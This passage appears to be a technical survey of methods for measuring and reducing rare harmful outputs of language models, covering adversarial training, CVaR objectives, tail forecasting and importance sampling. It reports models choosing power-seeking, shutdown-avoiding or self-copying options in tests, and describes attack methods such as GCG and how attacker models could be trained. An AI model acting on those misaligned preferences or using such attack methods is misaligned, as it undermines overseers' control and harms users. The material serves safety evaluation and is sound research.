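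#### What RePULSe achieved

In the first test, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens. This deliberately small setup let the researchers calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a listed word, usually a swear word. With PPO and REINFORCE, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With RePULSe, it fell much further, and the average reward was nearly the same. But the test had no drift penalty, and typical completions by the end were "member member" and "contributor contributor", so it provides little evidence about whether RePULSe can keep a model useful.

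The main tests used two small chat models, one with 135 million parameters and answers of up to 20 tokens, the other with a billion parameters and answers of up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it below a strict cutoff, which they chose after reading examples. They compared RePULSe with PPO, with REINFORCE, with versions of REINFORCE that penalised low rewards more heavily, and with a version of RePULSe that drew its bad answers from the defender itself. They gave every method the same total number of samples, and because RePULSe needs two sets of answers for each update, it made only half as many updates to the defender.

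Even so, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance, which here includes the drift penalty, and the probability of a bad answer. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only in the settings where bad answers were rarest. Once a model has nearly the best possible average, making bad answers rarer has to lower that average, and RePULSe aims to reduce the loss.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they measured CVaR, using the worst 0.01% of answers for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. The smaller model's result is based on very little data. They trained ten copies of that model and tested each on 50,000 answers, so each copy's CVaR was the average of five answers. Having ten copies helps, but 50 answers in total is still a small sample.

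RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of attacks using GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful prompt. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers scored below the cutoff. They tried only ten prompts, so a single prompt changes the success rate for a trained model by ten percentage points.

None of the baselines used CVaR training. In their discussion of related work, Zhao and colleagues object that it wastes most of its samples. The closest baseline is the version of RePULSe without a learned sampler, which also learns from the defender's own worst answers. Full RePULSe did better than this version, which supports using a learned sampler but doesn't show that RePULSe would beat a well-tuned CVaR method.

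The result also depends on how long the models train. With weaker drift penalties, RePULSe could beat the baselines when every method made two passes through the prompts. But two passes of RePULSe use about as many samples as four passes of a baseline, and RePULSe fell far behind baselines that made four passes. The researchers expect it to overtake them with much more training. They also warn that a model that starts out safe may give the sampler too few bad answers to learn from, which could be a serious obstacle for the models developers most want to test.

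RePULSe's sampler writes answers to fixed prompts, so it isn't an attacker in the usual sense. It can show that a model might help someone steal a car, but not which wording of the request would make the model do so. On harmless prompts, the sampler's answers tended towards nonsense, which the reward model also scores poorly.

### What caution costs on average

Chaudhary and colleagues had already used CVaR to train language models in 2024. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. The risk-averse version samples answers, ranks them by reward and updates the model on the worst ones. The designer has to set α before training.

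Liu and colleagues, whose model lets a user adjust α after training, reran this earlier method for comparison on three tasks: responding to harmful requests, completing film reviews with a positive tone, and continuing text without becoming toxic. The results below are for a model with 70 million parameters. Higher scores are better, and the last column comes closest to ordinary average performance.

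| Task and score | Trained on | Average over worst 20% | Average over worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safety score | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Film reviews: probability of positive tone | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Text continuation: probability of not being toxic | Worst 10% | 0.895 | 0.914 |
| | Worst 90% | 0.708 | 0.906 |

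Training on the worst 10% greatly improved tail performance in every task. It lowered near-average performance only for film reviews, from 0.89 to 0.79, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (about 0.25). On the two safety tasks, the model trained this way did better on both measures. One possible reason is that the reward there measures only safety, so a model isn't penalized for refusing too much. The table doesn't measure whether the model's answers were still helpful.

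Liu and colleagues' method replaces the ranking step with a small network that predicts the quantile threshold for each prompt and value of α. The network can use what it learned from other prompts, so the method doesn't have to estimate each threshold from a handful of answers. Their single adjustable model scored about as well as separate models trained for each α, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. Stating α in the prompt of an untrained model worked poorly.

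However, the results for larger models are hard to accept as reported. For the earlier method on harmful requests, the paper gives 20 scores for each size of model. Every score for the 2.8-billion-parameter model is exactly 0.05 higher than its counterpart for the 70-million-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, 18 of the 20 are exactly 0.11 higher, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Scores for separately trained models wouldn't normally differ by a constant. Someone should reproduce these experiments, including those on the smallest model, before a developer relies on them.

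The experiments also don't reach the worst few percent. The smallest α in training was 10%, so with 32 answers per prompt, the tail held about three answers, and at α = 1% it would hold about a third of an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α, although energy planners often try values from 10% down to 1%.

### Limiting the tail without retraining

A developer can also leave the model as it is and filter its outputs. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an automated scorer to rate outputs and hold back those that score above a cutoff. People label a sample of outputs to show how far the scorer can be trusted. The developer then uses these labels to choose a cutoff strict enough to keep the CVaR of harm, as people judge it, below a set limit with high confidence.

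Having people decide what counts as harm addresses one weakness of training on an automated score, but tail data is still scarce. With 1,000 labelled cases and α = 1%, the bound depends mostly on ten of them, so the cutoff has to include a wide margin for error. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, but an attacker can choose different prompts.

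### What an attacker trained on CVaR would do

None of these papers trains an attacker on CVaR, and the existing methods would have to be changed to train one usefully. These methods improve a learner's least successful cases. An attacker's reward is the harm it causes, so it would learn to make its weakest attacks more harmful. It would prefer a prompt that always causes a harm of 0.2 to one that causes a harm of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An attacker that is meant to find serious failures has to maximise the harm in its most successful cases.

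The drift-penalty example shows how such an attacker would differ from the others. In that example, one in 1,000 of the reference model's prompts always draws a harm of 1, the rest draw none, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Attacker's objective | Harmful prompt's share of its output |
|---|---|
| Average harm | 96% |
| Best of 100 tries | 5% |
| CVaR at α = 1% | 1% |

CVaR at 1% reaches its maximum as soon as 1% of the prompts are harmful. More harmful prompts would increase the drift penalty without raising CVaR, so the attacker would write almost like the reference model for the other 99%. It could still try many other prompts, but a tester would get only about ten harmful ones in every 1,000. Average harm is therefore the better objective for collecting examples of a known failure.

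CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity. If one prompt produces a harm of 100 once in 1,000 answers and another produces 0.1 every time, both average 0.1, so an attacker trained on average harm gets the same reward for either. At α = 1%, their CVaRs are 10 and 0.1. The expected worst of 100 answers is about 9.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so max@100 would also favour the first.

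Max@k credits an attempt by how far it beats the best of the others, while CVaR credits it by how far it exceeds the quantile. If the top two attempts in a group of 100 score 0.95 and 0.94 and the quantile is 0.4, max@100 credits the first with 0.01 and the second with nothing. CVaR reinforces both, with credits of 0.55 and 0.54. That might help an attacker keep more than one serious attack in its repertoire, although the objective doesn't require the two attacks to be different.

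With a binary judge, the attacker would stop learning once more than 1% of its attempts succeeded. It therefore needs graded scores that are accurate at the top of the scale, where a judge's false alarms would most affect what the attacker learns.

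## Anthropic's forecasts of the riskiest prompt

The worst 1% of a 1,000-prompt test is only ten prompts, which is very few to train on or measure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a test of about 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt will be when a model receives ten or a hundred times as many.

The forecast starts from each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. If the highest values of $p$ rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, a developer can estimate how high they would be for more prompts than were tested, even if no answer in the test was harmful.

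### From ten scores to a forecast

The quantile $Q_p(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ meets or exceeds, and its tail fraction is $\alpha=1/n$. A test of 1,000 prompts gives rough values for $Q_p(100)$ and $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but not for $Q_p(100{,}000)$.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has $p=10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $p=10^{-4}$. Each tenfold rise in the number of prompts has made $p$ a hundred times larger. If that continued, $p$ would be 1% at 10,000 prompts, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each probability into a score:

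$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, $-\log p$ falls from infinity to 0, so $\psi$ rises from minus infinity to infinity. Any score, however high, converts back into a probability below 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

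To find $a$ and $b$, the developer ranks the $m$ test prompts by score, estimates the share at the $i$-th highest score as $i/(m+1)$, and uses least squares to fit a line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these ten scores range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

The forecast for one prompt in $n$ is the score at which $S=1/n$. There $\log S=-\log n$, so

$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

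The published paper has $\log n-b$ in place of $\log n+b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the plus sign. Undoing the conversion then gives

$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{-Q_\psi(n)}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, each tenfold rise in $n$ shrinks $-\log p$ by the same proportion. In the example, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold rise shrinks it by a third.

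| Number of prompts | $-\log_{10}p$ for the riskiest | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

The line through the two observed points has $a\approx-5.7$ and $b\approx-19.5$. With the sign as printed, the formula would give about 99% at both 100 and 10,000 prompts, but the observed value at 100 prompts is one in a million. The published forecasts are far more accurate than that, so the sign error is probably only in the write-up.

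Small errors in the observed scores grow as the line is extended. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had $p=2\times10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.039. If it had $p=5\times10^{-5}$, the forecast would be 0.006. A fourfold difference in the test therefore produces more than a sixfold difference in the forecast, and the top value in a sample of 1,000 can easily vary by more than fourfold. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which test set is used, and they leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

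### Three ways to state the risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities for $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest of them, $\max_i p_i$. The forecast is $Q_p(n)$.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts with $p$ above a threshold $\tau$. To forecast it, they find the $n'$ at which $Q_p(n')=\tau$, and the answer is $1/n'$.
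- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

In the example, the worst-query risk at 100,000 prompts is 1.7%. The line reaches $p=10\%$ at about 2.6 million prompts, so the behaviour frequency for that threshold is one in 2.6 million. The aggregate risk at 100,000 prompts is about 12%, because thousands of slightly risky prompts also contribute to it. At a million prompts it is about 74%, even though no single prompt is likely to fail more than a few per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risks in their data where no individual prompt was very dangerous.

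These quantities correspond closely to an attacker's possible objectives. Worst-query risk is a maximum over prompts, and behaviour frequency describes the tail. If the prompts are drawn independently, aggregate risk is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average elicitation probability, so for a given $n$ it depends only on the mean. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts therefore has the same aggregate risk as one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt. For a large enough $n$, the worst-query risk is 100% for the first model and 1% for the second.

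### How close the forecasts came

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each, meant to draw out harmful information. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers split the prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment, then compared each forecast with what the larger set contained.

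Measuring $p$ by sampling answers would have taken a great deal of computation, so Anthropic's researchers mostly used the probability that the target would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate exactly without sampling. This is only a proxy, because other sentences could reveal the same information. Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less computation.

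As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores and took the forecast from its upper tail. They call this baseline log-normal because it makes $-\log p$ log-normally distributed. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
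|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, which is better than the baseline's 250 but still large. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of these large misses. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. In Anthropic's summary of the work, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when extrapolating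 from 900 prompts to 90,000.

The baseline did badly because ordinary prompts determine most of its shape. Going from 100 test prompts to 1,000 reduced its error by only 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the line. For behaviour frequency, more data made the baseline worse. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) describes this as a general hazard of estimating tail risk. Data from the tail are scarce, so people fit a familiar curve, such as the normal distribution, to all the data, and they may systematically underestimate the tail if the curve is wrong.

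The baseline underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, and the line did so 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method, but about 63% is a better standard for a forecast of $Q_p(n)$. Even an exact forecast would underestimate the maximum that often, because the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds $Q_p(n)$ is $1-(1-1/n)^n$. By this standard, the line leans further towards overestimation than the 34% suggests, though overestimation is the better error for a safety test.

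In a smaller test, Anthropic measured $p$ by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for a key term. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest $p$ in deployment would equal the highest in the test gave an average error of 0.47 powers of ten. When the highest $p$ was below one half in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast correctly predicted a value above one half 75% of the time. The errors were small partly because the probabilities were much higher than in the main tests. A forecast of 0.3, for example, can't be more than about half a power of ten too low, because a probability can't exceed 1.

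#### Misaligned actions

The misaligned-action tests used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a chatbot) for fields such as sales, law and medicine. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

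The line's forecasts of the highest $p$ had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a forecast matters most. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined answers across ten questions, the two methods had similar errors. The line was much better at forecasting how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option. The researchers note that a multiple-choice answer may not reflect what a model would do when it can act freely.

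#### Choosing between two attackers

The forecasts can also guide the search for failures. A tester who wants the prompt with the highest $p$ might have to choose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the prompts. Sonnet's prompts are generally better, but the same budget buys 10 to 100 times as many from Haiku. Comparing average success would ignore this difference in numbers, so Jones and colleagues tried 100 to 1,000 prompts from each attacker, extended both lines to the number of prompts the budget would buy from each, and picked the attacker with the higher forecast.

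The forecast picked the better attacker in 63% of 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won most often. When the attackers' best prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's worst-query risk was higher for any given number of prompts and grew faster, but the forecast correctly favoured using ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

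The gain over 54% is modest, which may be partly because the forecasts tend to overestimate, and do so more the further they extrapolate. Haiku's line always has to extend further than Sonnet's, so this error would favour Haiku.

### Why the top scores might form a line

The method borrows from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and far tails. Its central theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. If the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, for tails that fall off roughly exponentially; Fréchet, for heavier tails; and Weibull, for tails with an upper limit.

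A related result describes every case above a high threshold $u$, not just the maximum. For most common distributions, the amount by which a harm $Z$ exceeds $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr[Z-u>y\mid Z>u]=\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape parameter $\xi$ determines the type of tail. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail with an upper limit. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, whose logarithm is linear in $y$. Jones and colleagues assume $\xi=0$ for their scores.

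Anthropic's researchers expected a straight line by analogy with model training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the model's prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Picking the best of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so $\log(-\log p)$ for the best prompt might fall in a straight line against $\log n$. This argument is an intuition, and the main support for the method is how accurate its forecasts were.

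Whether a tail is exponential or bounded depends on the scale on which it is measured. If the scores $\psi$ have a Gumbel tail with slope $a$, the probabilities have a tail with an upper limit and $\xi=1/a$, which is about $-0.18$ in the earlier example.

Ten scores are far too few to check the assumption. When the number $k$ of cases above the threshold is large, the standard error of the usual estimate of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. With $k=10$ and a true $\xi$ of 0, this gives roughly 0.3, so the ten scores could plausibly come from a heavy tail or from one with an upper limit.

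*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 cases above the threshold, adding noise to a small model's inputs appeared to raise $\xi$ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in $\xi$ between two models requires at least 1,570 cases above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. This is a minimum because Zhou's full procedure is stricter than the test used in the calculation.

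### When severity has no finite average

The value of $\xi$ matters most for severity. Averaging the excess over the threshold means adding up the chance of exceeding each level:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z-u\mid Z>u]=\int_0^\infty\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}dy=\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\quad\text{for }\xi<1$$

For $\xi\ge1$ the integral is infinite, and so is the mean harm. CVaR is then infinite for every $\alpha$, because discarding the milder cases doesn't remove the part of the tail that makes the integral diverge. Deo gives the same condition in terms of $1/\xi$: CVaR is finite only if $1/\xi>1$. The expected worst of $k$ outcomes is also infinite, but quantiles stay finite, which is another argument for using them.

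An example of the borderline case, $\xi=1$, is a model whose harm exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z$ for every $z$ above 1. Harms between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3 to the mean. Harms between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common and ten times as large, so they also contribute 2.3. Every later tenfold band contributes the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

A test of this model would still produce an ordinary-looking average harm, typically about 9 over 1,000 conversations and about 16 over a million. Neither result would show that the average never converges, and the usual error bars would be meaningless because they assume a finite variance.

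No real harm is infinite, so the true mean is finite. If the largest possible harm in this example were eight billion, the mean would be about 24. But the average in a typical test of 1,000 conversations would be well under half of that, because most of the rest comes from events too rare to appear in the test. This maximum would also affect the mean more than anything the tester had observed.

A sample with a well-behaved tail doesn't rule out an infinite mean. Suppose one conversation in a million draws its harm from a distribution with an infinite mean, and the others do little harm. The overall mean would be infinite, but a test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss the rare kind. Deo proves a related result for heavy tails: however small a KL divergence one allows, some distribution within that divergence of a finite-mean distribution has an infinite mean.

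One response is to report the worst CVaR among all distributions close to the one that fits the data. Deo finds that the usual definitions of "close" make this worst case far too large. Under the chi-squared divergence, a common choice, the worst-case CVaR for a heavy tail grows roughly as the square of the fitted distribution's CVaR. Deo instead estimates the tail at a moderate level where data exist, extrapolates it to the level of interest, and excludes distributions with tails heavier than the extrapolated one. For heavy tails, the method guarantees only that the logarithm of the estimated CVaR grows at the right rate, so the estimate itself could still be wrong by a large factor. The guarantee also assumes that the tail continues in the same regular way beyond the data.

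Anthropic forecasts elicitation probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so their mean can't be infinite. These probabilities measure how often a prompt produces a failure, not how severe the failure is. A rude reply and deadly instructions therefore count the same unless the developer defines the behaviours separately and makes a forecast for each.

Forecasting severity would need graded scores without a low ceiling, and most judges don't provide them. Zhou's toxicity classifier gave scores between 0 and 1. Scores with a maximum can't have a heavy tail, but a first analysis of four models suggested very heavy tails, with $\xi$ between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates ranged from $-0.18$ to about 0.

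### Kinds of prompt the test never saw

In all of Jones and colleagues' experiments, one model wrote both the test prompts and the deployment prompts for each topic, from one set of instructions. This removes a major difficulty of real deployment, where users are more varied and change over time.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error in a forecast of the highest score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx\text{noise}+\text{curvature}-\text{missing kinds}$$

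The noise comes from having few scores, so it is present even when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores, it raises the forecast on average. The method treats the top score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is rarer than that on average, so the scores predicted by the fitted line rise too quickly with $n$. This may explain much of the overestimation in the original experiments.

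Curvature, the error from a tail that isn't straight, can push the forecast either way, whereas missing kinds of prompt always push it down. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a test without them describes the ordinary prompts accurately, but not the attacks. A better curve wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the attacks.

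They built that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set. They randomly split the same collection into test and deployment prompts, so a change in users can't explain the result.

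The errors grew when the sources differed. In the password experiment, testing only on the mildest family of attacks and deploying against the others raised the average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast one from the other, and train the model to reduce the error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. The method needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a run without one, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts about threefold. Training requires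 scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many later forecasts from small tests.

### From 100,000 prompts to billions

The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated with distinct prompts had 90,000 of them. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. A developer could have tested that many prompts directly. Testing billions to check a forecast would cost far too much, which is also why a forecast at that scale would be useful.

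Anthropic's researchers argue that forecasting for billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. With a test of 1,000 prompts, they fit the line over a single tenfold range, from the top 1% of scores to the top 0.1%. A billion prompts is six tenfold steps beyond that test, and their experiments went at most three. Each further step may also include rarer kinds of prompt that a line through the earlier scores would not reveal.

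The forecasts also assume that attackers don't learn from the model's replies. The simulated attackers wrote every prompt from the same instructions, regardless of the target's earlier answers. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, or a person who rewords a request after each refusal, changes the distribution of prompts with every attempt. A forecast based on scores from the early attempts could then be much too low.

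## Estimating rare outputs to a single prompt

A forecast of the riskiest prompt depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. Most testers sample only one answer per prompt. Angell and colleagues show how much that can miss. They put their 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and four other models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
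|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of answers per request. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers it failed on more.

Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, but Olmo's result suggests that most are not. If the judge's false-alarm rate was the same for every model, it was at most about one in 50,000, which could explain no more than 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. The rate could differ between models, though.

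Repeated sampling changes the average rate of unsafe answers much less than it changes the number of prompts found to produce one. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 5,694 prompts. Going from five answers per prompt to 150 raised the share of unsafe answers only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. They also trained a classifier on the first five answers to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of these prompts it ranked as riskiest included 25% of the ones that later failed. Their judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers, so some of the new failures are probably false alarms.

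### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes small probabilities cheaper to measure. The tester draws answers from a second model, the sampler, which gives harmful answers often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the target gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $g(y\mid x)$ for the sampler's probability of the same answer, and $h=1$ if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The prompt's elicitation probability $\mu$ is then

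$$\mu=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,h(x,y)=\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)$$

The second sum is an average over the sampler's answers, so the tester can estimate it from $N$ of them:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i)$$

The estimate weights each harmful answer by $p/g$, which can be calculated exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The estimate is right on average as long as the sampler can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

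Suppose the target has two harmful answers to a request, a blunt one and a hedged one, and that $\mu$ is 0.01%, or $10^{-4}$.

| Probability of | Blunt answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.002% | 0.008% |
| Good sampler | 10% | 40% |
| Poor sampler | 50% | 0.01% |

The good sampler makes both harmful answers 5,000 times more likely, so each has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate will be about $250\times0.0002/500=10^{-4}$, with a standard error below 5% of that. Sampling the target directly 500 times would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time. Matching the good sampler's accuracy would take about five million direct samples.

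The poor sampler gives harmful answers just as often, but almost all of them are blunt. In 95% of tests with 500 samples, the hedged answer never appears and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. In most of the other tests, the hedged answer appears once, with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is about 0.16%, 16 times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but a tester who runs the test once will probably get the low figure and see nothing wrong with it.

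Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1N\Big[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the sampler's answers that are harmful, and $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the sampler's mix of harmful answers is from the target's. Both samplers have an $r$ of about 0.5. The good one has $D=0$, while the poor one has a $D$ of about 3,200, so it is only 1.6 times as efficient as direct sampling. This problem is hard to detect because the answers with the largest weights are the least likely to appear in a test.

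Long answers make this problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the target is 10% more likely than the sampler to choose each of 100 tokens, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

### How well it works

Angell and colleagues make their sampler by weakening the target model's tendency to refuse, using the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. This needs no retraining. Two further settings keep the sampler close to the target. One blends the target's probabilities into the sampler's at each token. If the target contributes half of the blend, no token's ratio of target to sampler probability can exceed 2. The other uses the sampler only for the opening of an answer and the target for the rest, so every later token has a ratio of 1.

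They tuned these settings on 10% of the requests and used the same sampler for every request. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The method helped most where the behaviour was rarest. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and made-up facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions.

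The evidence is weakest for the smallest probabilities. The reference values came from 10,000 direct answers per request, and the comparison left out requests where none of those answers was a failure. A request with a true failure probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of entering the comparison, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

Yang and colleagues point out that this method also needs examples of the failure to build and tune its sampler. Their method trains the sampler's weights to optimize a related signal, such as the probability of a command that the failure would require, so it can start before anyone has seen the failure. On small models, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting training, for events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. But these events were the appearance of particular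 tokens, which are much easier to define and check than harmful advice.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which needs no second model. The target writes many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method copies the unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts their weights so that the total stays the same. If an unfinished answer with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0001.

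In their comparison on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, this method's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those from Angell and colleagues' method by 31% to 129%. However, the harmful answers weren't very rare, with true probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Sampling the target directly with the same total budget would have given standard errors of about 7% to 28%, so the test doesn't show that either method was worth using. The less safe sampler was also hardly less safe than the target, and gave harmful answers less often for two of the three kinds of request. In a separate test with a true probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions of this method needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling.

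The new method does have a clear advantage if the definition of harm changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused their old samples. Most of the new method's estimates stayed within a few per cent of the true value, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low at the lowest threshold. A sampler built to find one kind of harm may rarely produce the kinds a developer later adds to the definition.

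### The effect of rewording

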